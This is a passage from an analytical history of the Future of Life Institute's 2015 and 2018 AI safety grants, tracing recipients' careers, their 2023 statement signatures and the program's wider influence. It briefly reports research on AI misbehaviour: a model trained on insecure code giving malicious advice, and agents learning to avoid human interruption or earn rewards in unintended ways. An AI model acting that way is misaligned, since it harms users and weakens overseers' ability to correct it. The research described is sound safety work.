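The recipients who already feared loss of control mostly stayed. By 2023 Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center, Katja Grace still led AI Impacts, and Owain Evans worked at Truthful AI, according to their entries in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In 2025 Evans and colleagues showed that a language model trained only to write insecure code could start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

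Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. That was roughly sixteen times what FLI had given him a year earlier, so it would be odd to credit FLI's money with his later output. In 2025 AAAI, whose own panel had doubted in 2009 that the central problem of AI safety would ever arise, gave him a $25,000 prize for work that benefits humanity. Robohub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the citation's praise for "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety".

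Bostrom's centre mattered more for the people it brought in than for Bostrom's own career. In *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the University of Oxford promised that the grant would help make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines. In its first full year, the centre hired Miles Brundage as its policy research fellow. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, set up a research group on the global politics of AI with Carrick Flynn of Bostrom's institute. According to the institute's *Annual Review 2016*, the group had eleven researchers and more than thirty volunteers.

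In 2018 FLI gave Dafoe $276,000 for what had become the Governance of AI Programme. The centre that received the largest grant helped to establish the careers of Dafoe and Brundage. By 2023 Brundage was head of policy research at OpenAI and Dafoe led a team on strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. The centre no longer exists, because Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024.

FLI's grants were not the only reason for this. In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute grew by a third, to about 24 people, and raised £1.4 million in new pledges. It also supported Evans through a program named after another donor, Alexander Tamas. Still, the grants did reinforce one another. Researchers from Oxford and DeepMind held a monthly seminar on AI safety, and at one session Evans led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Russell's team had developed with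 FLI's support.

### The second round

In its call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute (2015) said it expected later competitions to focus on the areas that proved most successful. When it awarded ten more grants in 2018, it continued to fund value learning and strategy but dropped most of the other subjects.

| | First round, 2015 | Second round, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 37 | 10 |
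| Total | $6,704,830 | $2,000,036 |
| Median grant | $125,000 | About $222,000 |
| Largest grant | $1,500,000 | $276,000 |
| Recipients among the displayed signers of the 2023 extinction statement | 12 (32%) | 5 (50%) |

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, told Conn that the first round had covered diverse topics, while the second would concentrate on the safety of artificial general intelligence and on strategy. None of the 2018 grants funded research on weapons, liability, jobs or financial markets. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received $276,000 to study how people could control a mathematically idealised general intelligence. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model when competitors in a race to build AI would keep or break a safety agreement. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, proposed a guide to utility functions (numerical scores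 for how good each outcome is) for people who theorise about general AI.

Only two of the 37 first-round recipients, Ermon and Evans, won money in the second round, despite FLI's advice in 2015 to start small and come back for more. This doesn't show that the others had lost interest, because FLI has not said who applied, and the narrower second call left out much of what FLI had funded before. Michael Wellman, for example, was studying whether trading programs could set off a financial crisis and had no obvious project to submit.

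The eight newcomers included prominent academics outside the risk-focused organisations. Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford received $250,000 to build models of human preferences, Peter Stone of the University of Texas received $200,000 for work on robots that take moral feedback, and Josh Tenenbaum of MIT received $150,000 to study how people cooperate fairly. FLI was therefore still trying to recruit mainstream researchers in 2018, but for work closer to its own fears. It also seems to have given up on the small budgets that Open Philanthropy thought had deterred good teams, since the typical grant was larger.

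### Who signed what

In 2023 several groups asked AI researchers to take a public position, which allows a comparison of views across all the recipients. The lists that the organisers display include these names.

| Statement | What it asks for | First-round recipients | Second-round recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Asaro, Conitzer, Kumar, Russell, Selman, Vardi | Han, Hernandez-Orallo |
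| AAAI leaders' letter, 2023 | More research on AI's risks, and wider access to models | Dietterich, Rossi, Selman, Veloso | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for the risk of extinction, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Christiano, Conitzer, Evans, Grace, Kumar, Platzer, Russell, Selman, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wellman, Ziebart | Dafoe, Evans, Han, Hernandez-Orallo, Miller |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Russell | None |

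A name missing from the published lists doesn't show that the person refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute displayed only a sample of prominent names from more than 27,000 signatures on the pause letter. For the superintelligence statement, Russell is the only recipient named among the prominent signers in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. That announcement is dated March 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shows that the statement came out on 22 October 2025. Russell said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers thought could cause human extinction.

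The extinction statement is the most useful of the four because it is a single sentence only about catastrophe. Nine of the twelve first-round grantees who signed it had not publicly expressed fear of catastrophe before they applied to FLI. Four of those nine are among the fourteen with no early sign of concern: Conitzer, Kumar, Platzer and Ziebart.

Bart Selman changed his position most visibly. He had co-written the sceptical AAAI report of 2009, and he is the only recipient who appears on all of the first three lists in the table. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Bart Selman*, he argued that nobody can fully understand the future path of AI, so some research money should go to guarding against existential risks. In slides for a US National Science Board panel, Selman (2024) wanted AI research programs to pay particular attention to ethics, interpretability and compatibility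 with people. But the FLI grant probably doesn't explain the change, which had begun before he applied. He received $24,950, one of FLI's smallest grants, to estimate from the theory of computation how quickly machines might move from human-level to superhuman ability.

Moshe Vardi also changed his position. In 2012 he distanced himself from people who expected machines to escape human control, but in 2023 he signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Wellman, who had sat on the sceptical panel, also signed the extinction statement.

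### Would they have signed without FLI?

Recipients' earlier views hardly predicted who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. About a third of each group appears among the signers the Center displays: three of the nine recipients who had voiced concern about catastrophic risk before March 2015, four of the thirteen with general safety concern, and five of the fifteen with no earlier concern found. Bostrom, whose book had done more than any other to spread concern about catastrophic risk, is not displayed, so a missing name can't be read as a sign of doubt.

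Researchers whom FLI didn't fund provide a rough comparison. *AI Magazine* printed the names of 112 early signers of the 2015 letter, 17 of whom won first-round grants. Seven of those 17 (41%) later signed the extinction statement, as did 30 of the other 95 (32%). At the unfunded signers' rate, five or six of the 17 would have signed.

The pattern is similar for the AAAI panel. Two of its five funded members signed (Selman and Wellman), as did four of the twenty who did not win a grant in the first round (Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, David McAllester and Sheila McIlraith). If one fewer of the five had signed, the rates would have been equal.

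Both comparisons are imperfect. The 95 include FLI's own founders and several people who worked on AI risk for a living, which raises their rate. Some may also have applied to FLI and been rejected. Still, if the money had greatly changed people's views, figures like these should show it, and they don't.

Much else had changed by the time people signed the extinction statement, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) dates to 30 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared and less than three months after GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent deep learning, head the list of signers, and neither won an FLI grant. A professor who took up safety research after 2016 could also get money from Open Philanthropy, find a job on a company's safety team or join colleagues who already worked on the subject. So the later a recipient's interest appears,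 the weaker it is as evidence of FLI's influence. Conitzer's first paper on moral judgement, written under the grant, is stronger evidence than his signature six years later.

### The recipients who kept their doubts

Thomas Dietterich, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso signed the letter from AAAI's past and present leaders, but do not appear among the displayed signers of the pause letter or the extinction statement. The AAAI letter lists errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse by "bad actors" and effects on jobs, but does not mention extinction or loss of control. Its signers wanted governments to fund research on large models and regulate applications, and wanted companies to give universities access to their systems. They also hoped that AI could provide some of the oversight.

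This is very close to what Dietterich and Horvitz had written in January 2015. Selman, Horvitz and Mackworth signed both this letter and the extinction statement, so the letter's position is also compatible with greater alarm.

Dietterich's later criticism was mostly about how well AI systems work. In a 2023 talk, "What's Wrong with Large Language Models and What We Should Be Building Instead", he complained that language models contradict themselves, make false statements and cost too much to update. He wanted to split them into separate parts for language, facts and reasoning, so that people could check and correct each one.

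Veloso left university robotics to run AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Rossi became IBM's global leader for AI ethics, a job closer to the subject of her grant than almost any other recipient's later job. Both kept to the milder concern that FLI's call for proposals had asked for.

Michael Wooldridge does not appear on any of the four lists. His FLI project was to draft a code of ethics for AI research, modeled on medicine's, starting with medical AI, self-driving vehicles and trading programs. According to the project summary, the team would also explore whether such a code could anticipate the risks of superintelligence research. He has since become one of Britain's best-known explainers of AI and generally told audiences to worry more about present harms than about machines taking over.

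In 2025 AAAI published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 25 people. Six of them were first-round recipients: Rossi, who chaired the panel, Dietterich, Wooldridge, Selman, Russell and Conitzer. The panel surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and about 70% opposed halting research on it until people could fully control it. The panel didn't necessarily share these opinions, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Russell signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence seven months after the report.

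Conitzer took a middle position. In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), he joined Horvitz, McIlraith and Stone, a second-round recipient, in proposing ten priorities for AI research and policy. They thought the next few decades might be a turning point comparable to the industrial revolution, and discussed protecting against AI's harms alongside securing its benefits. Conitzer had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement a year earlier, but Stone is not on the displayed list of signatories for either.

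## Did the program draw in researchers it did not fund?

The grants seem to have changed few of their recipients' views, but they could have influenced researchers who received no funding. A computer scientist who saw professors at Stanford and Berkeley accept grants for AI safety work might have decided it was a normal thing to work on.

FLI thought the program had drawn in researchers it did not fund. In *2015*, FLI's review of the year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference, and that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". She cited a Washington Post article from that December as confirmation that beneficial AI had gone mainstream. FLI says the reporter had interviewed Bostrom, Russell and FLI's president, among others.

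Open Philanthropy was more cautious. It believed the competition had led researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what safety work they might do, and had made such work seem more legitimate, but it didn't know how large these effects were.

The size of Musk's pledge makes it plausible that the program drew in researchers it did not fund. In August 2015 GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, so Musk had promised about as much as the two together would spend in five years.

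### 43 papers and 87 workshops

By the end of 2016, FLI credited its recipients with 87 workshops and the 43 papers on its list. Open Philanthropy repeated these figures as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety.

The reported workshops and papers are a poor guide to whether the program drew in researchers it did not fund. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* lists 87 workshops that recipients "organized and/or participated in", but elsewhere it says the grants funded only 15 workshops and five academic courses. Most of the 87 were therefore probably events that recipients merely attended, as professors do anyway. The papers mostly came from the teams FLI was paying, so they measure what the grants produced, not how far the subject spread.

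*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is an exception, because one of its two authors, Laurent Orseau, worked at Google DeepMind. He and Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, studied machines that learn from rewards and that people sometimes have to stop. Suppose a warehouse robot gets the most reward by fetching boxes from outside, but staff carry it indoors whenever it rains. It may learn that going out brings little reward and stay in, which nobody intended. Armstrong and Orseau worked out how a robot could learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some standard methods already come close, because they estimate the value of the best available action rather than the value of whatever happened next.

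FLI credited the paper to Bostrom's grant and thought DeepMind's involvement and the press coverage had "helped to mainstream" concerns about control. The grant's work did involve Orseau, whom FLI wasn't funding, but he had been publishing on self-modifying machines since 2011, so he was hardly new to the subject.

### Links to other institutions

Open Philanthropy also listed several indirect effects, with very different degrees of confidence.

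| Possible effect | Open Philanthropy's claim | How sure it was |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 2016 | The program supported it | Asserted |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) call for proposals, 2015 | Russell pressed for wording like FLI's, after NSF contacted him partly because of the open letter | Asserted for the letter, unsure for the grants |
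| DARPA's explainable AI program, 2016 | It may be related to the interest and press around the competition | Suspected, with no specific evidence |
| More accurate press coverage of AI risk | The competition may have contributed | Suspected, and unsure of the size of the change |

The workshop took place in New York in June 2016. Steinhardt (2016) asked in the call for papers, *CfP*, how anyone can be confident that a system that worked in the past will cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and how people can monitor it and step in. He borrowed FLI's phrase "robust and beneficial", but his examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants. A researcher could submit a paper without an opinion about superintelligence.

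The organisers held it again that December at NIPS, another of the field's main conferences. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* reports that this meeting featured 29 papers. A third workshop, at ICML in 2017, invited people from robotics, game theory, cognitive science and security, according to ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) describes a similar event, attended by about 100 people, at a third large conference. Safety therefore gained a recurring place at mainstream meetings within a year of the first grants and kept it.

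Seven of the eight people who ran the two 2016 workshops had obvious ties to the first round of grants. Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang and Adrian Weller were recipients. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was working on Russell's project, and FLI credits papers by Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI to Fallenstein's grant. The exception was David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. He led alignment work at Anthropic seven years later, but there is no evidence that the workshop led to this. It would be more informative to know how many of the people who wrote the 29 papers were new to safety, but nobody seems to have checked. Open Philanthropy thought the ICML workshop had helped the field grow, and disclosed that Steinhardt was one of its own technical advisers.

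The NSF link is the most interesting, because a government agency can reach far more professors than FLI could. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited research on systems that recognise their own limits, predict their own breakdowns and "behave as intended" after people start using them. It included systems that modify themselves, a favourite subject at MIRI.

But NSF set aside no money for the invitation. It said this was neither a special competition nor a new program, and proposals had to compete with others for an existing budget. NSF issued the letter on 28 August 2015, four days before FLI's first payments were due, so FLI-funded research could not have influenced it. The open letter might have influenced it, as might Dietterich and Horvitz, who had called for self-monitoring machines that January. NSF did not open a separate competition for safe learning systems until 2023, when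 Open Philanthropy shared the cost.

Open Philanthropy had little more than a hunch that FLI had influenced DARPA's program. DARPA planned the program during 2015, asked for proposals in August 2016 and began the research in 2017. It wanted to help intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous machines understand opaque systems. FLI was already funding Veloso's work on making robots explain their behavior, and the press was writing a lot about superintelligence at the time. But DARPA had a good reason of its own, since the most accurate learning systems were often the hardest to understand, and analysts need to know why a machine has flagged something.

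### What else made the subject grow?

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, the offshoot of the AAAI panel, began in December 2014, a month before the open letter. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), its organisers had expected their first report to take several years. Within months, public interest in AI persuaded them to hurry, and a panel of 17 published the report in September 2016.

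The report concentrated on transport, health care, policing and other parts of city life, and two years later Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI science fiction. It let researchers take AI's social effects seriously without taking up FLI's fears. But the two projects are hard to separate. FLI's publicity contributed to the public interest that hurried the Stanford study, and Peter Stone, who chaired the study's panel, later received a second-round FLI grant. Both projects also claim some influence on the White House's 2016 reports on AI.

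Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out before FLI had any grant money and probably did more than the grants to draw in students. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, begin with an imagined undergraduate who reads the book in a student group, follows the debate on online forums and takes a job at an AI company. They present this as close to a real career path, and it doesn't involve a professor with a safety grant.

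OpenAI, which Musk and others founded in December 2015, could offer such people salaries. Its backers pledged $1 billion, a hundred times what Musk had promised FLI, though they paid only a fraction of it. *Fear humans not artificial intelligence* (Love, 2016) described it as a company meant to prevent an evil AI from ending humanity. For a young researcher choosing a subject in 2016, a well-paid job in a famous laboratory was surely a better reason to take safety seriously than a small grant to somebody else.

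*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is harder to call a rival. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. It describes five problems that any machine learning student could start on: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing machines from earning rewards in unintended ways, supervising machines that do too much work for people to check, exploring without doing damage, and coping with conditions unlike those in training.

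"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, two of whom, Christiano and Steinhardt, had FLI grants. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, had sat on FLI's review panel, and the paper cites the open letter as an earlier call for such work. It appeared two days before the ICML workshop. But Amodei and two of the other authors were then at Google Brain, and the paper might well have appeared without FLI. Most of the people who link it to the program were already interested in AI safety in 2015.

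Deep learning was probably the largest cause. In 2013, before FLI existed, Google researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool a neural network, and much mainstream work on reliability followed from that. FLI largely missed this work because its winners did so little deep learning. As networks began to steer cars and read medical scans, their failures became a practical problem for people who had never heard of FLI.

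The timing also fits deep learning better than it fits the grants. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, long after the grants had ended. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. These accounts suggest that FLI did not make the subject respectable to most academics in 2015.

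These accounts may be compatible if FLI helped the milder part of AI safety, which is work on reliability. Krueger was talking about alignment and the people worried about existential risk, while the workshops that mainstream conferences accepted were about reliability.

### Did the publicity put people off?

Some AI researchers thought FLI was spreading a baseless fear. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, published an essay on 28 January 2015, thirteen days after Musk's pledge. Littman (2015) called the enslavement or destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction".

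He objected mainly to the intelligence explosion. He argued that faster chips need expensive factories and are limited by the laws of physics, and that many problems associated with human intelligence seem too hard for any fast program to solve exactly. People manage, he said, because they "cheat" by reasoning about a simplified model of the world. This weakens his case, because a machine can cheat too, and it only has to do so better than people to be hard to control.

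His complaint about the publicity is stronger. Reporters had taken the letter's line about machines doing "what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be building something uncontrollable. He thought this also made his colleagues look oblivious to danger. Yet he shared the letter's stated aim and welcomed discussion of how to make AI "robust and beneficial". He worried about trading programs crashing the economy and about who was missing from the field. FLI's call would have suited him well enough, despite the publicity.

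People at FLI were unhappy with that story. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) blamed journalists and called the letter even-handed. Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria, and that a machine takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna, an FLI co-founder, was alarmed that reporters had written almost only about superintelligence.

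Then Musk announced his $10 million, with a video in which he talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science added a note admitting it had underplayed FLI's interest in the subject. The letter was meant to reassure people like Littman, but the money came with the message that worried them. Any professors who stayed away as a result would not appear on any list of recipients, so this harm is as hard to measure as the benefit.

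### Who decides what counts as safety?

Scholars who study the field make a different criticism, about power. Ahmed and colleagues describe a close community, shaped by effective altruism and concern about existential risk, that sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They say large sums from sympathetic donors, above all the FTX Future Fund in 2022, spread its ideas to companies, universities and government. UC Santa Cruz (2025), announcing a talk by Shazeda Ahmed, asked how general AI had gone from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers treat as inevitable.

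*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues' concern about a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes rules for sharing evidence so that outsiders can challenge it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes an insular movement with overlapping funders that developed mainly outside universities, and connects its intellectual roots to eugenics. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. That is about thirty times FLI's first round.

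Some of this criticism applies to FLI. One donor supplied most of its money, the panel was small and anonymous, and several winners knew the organisers. But the charge that funders narrowed the subject doesn't fit the 2015 grants well. Most of the money went to universities, and the subjects included weapons, liability and taxes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should cover any harm from AI, and that confining it to catastrophes or to engineering would exclude useful expertise. FLI's first round came fairly close to covering the range of subjects that the paper recommends.

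A funder can also narrow a field through the size of its grants. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. FLI's median grant of $125,000 would not have paid for many such studies, even if FLI welcomed the topic.

FLI's second round was much narrower, and the first round's breadth doesn't seem to have lasted in the wider field either. Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (the study of present harms such as bias) among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of the coauthor ties were between people working in the same area, when it would have been about half if authors who worked in only one area had paired up at random.

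The split may be less severe than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. But just 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two sides, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of ties within one side rose to about 91%. Their data start in 2020, so they can't show whether the two sides were any closer in 2015, when FLI funded Asaro's work on liability and Fallenstein's on superintelligence from the same budget.
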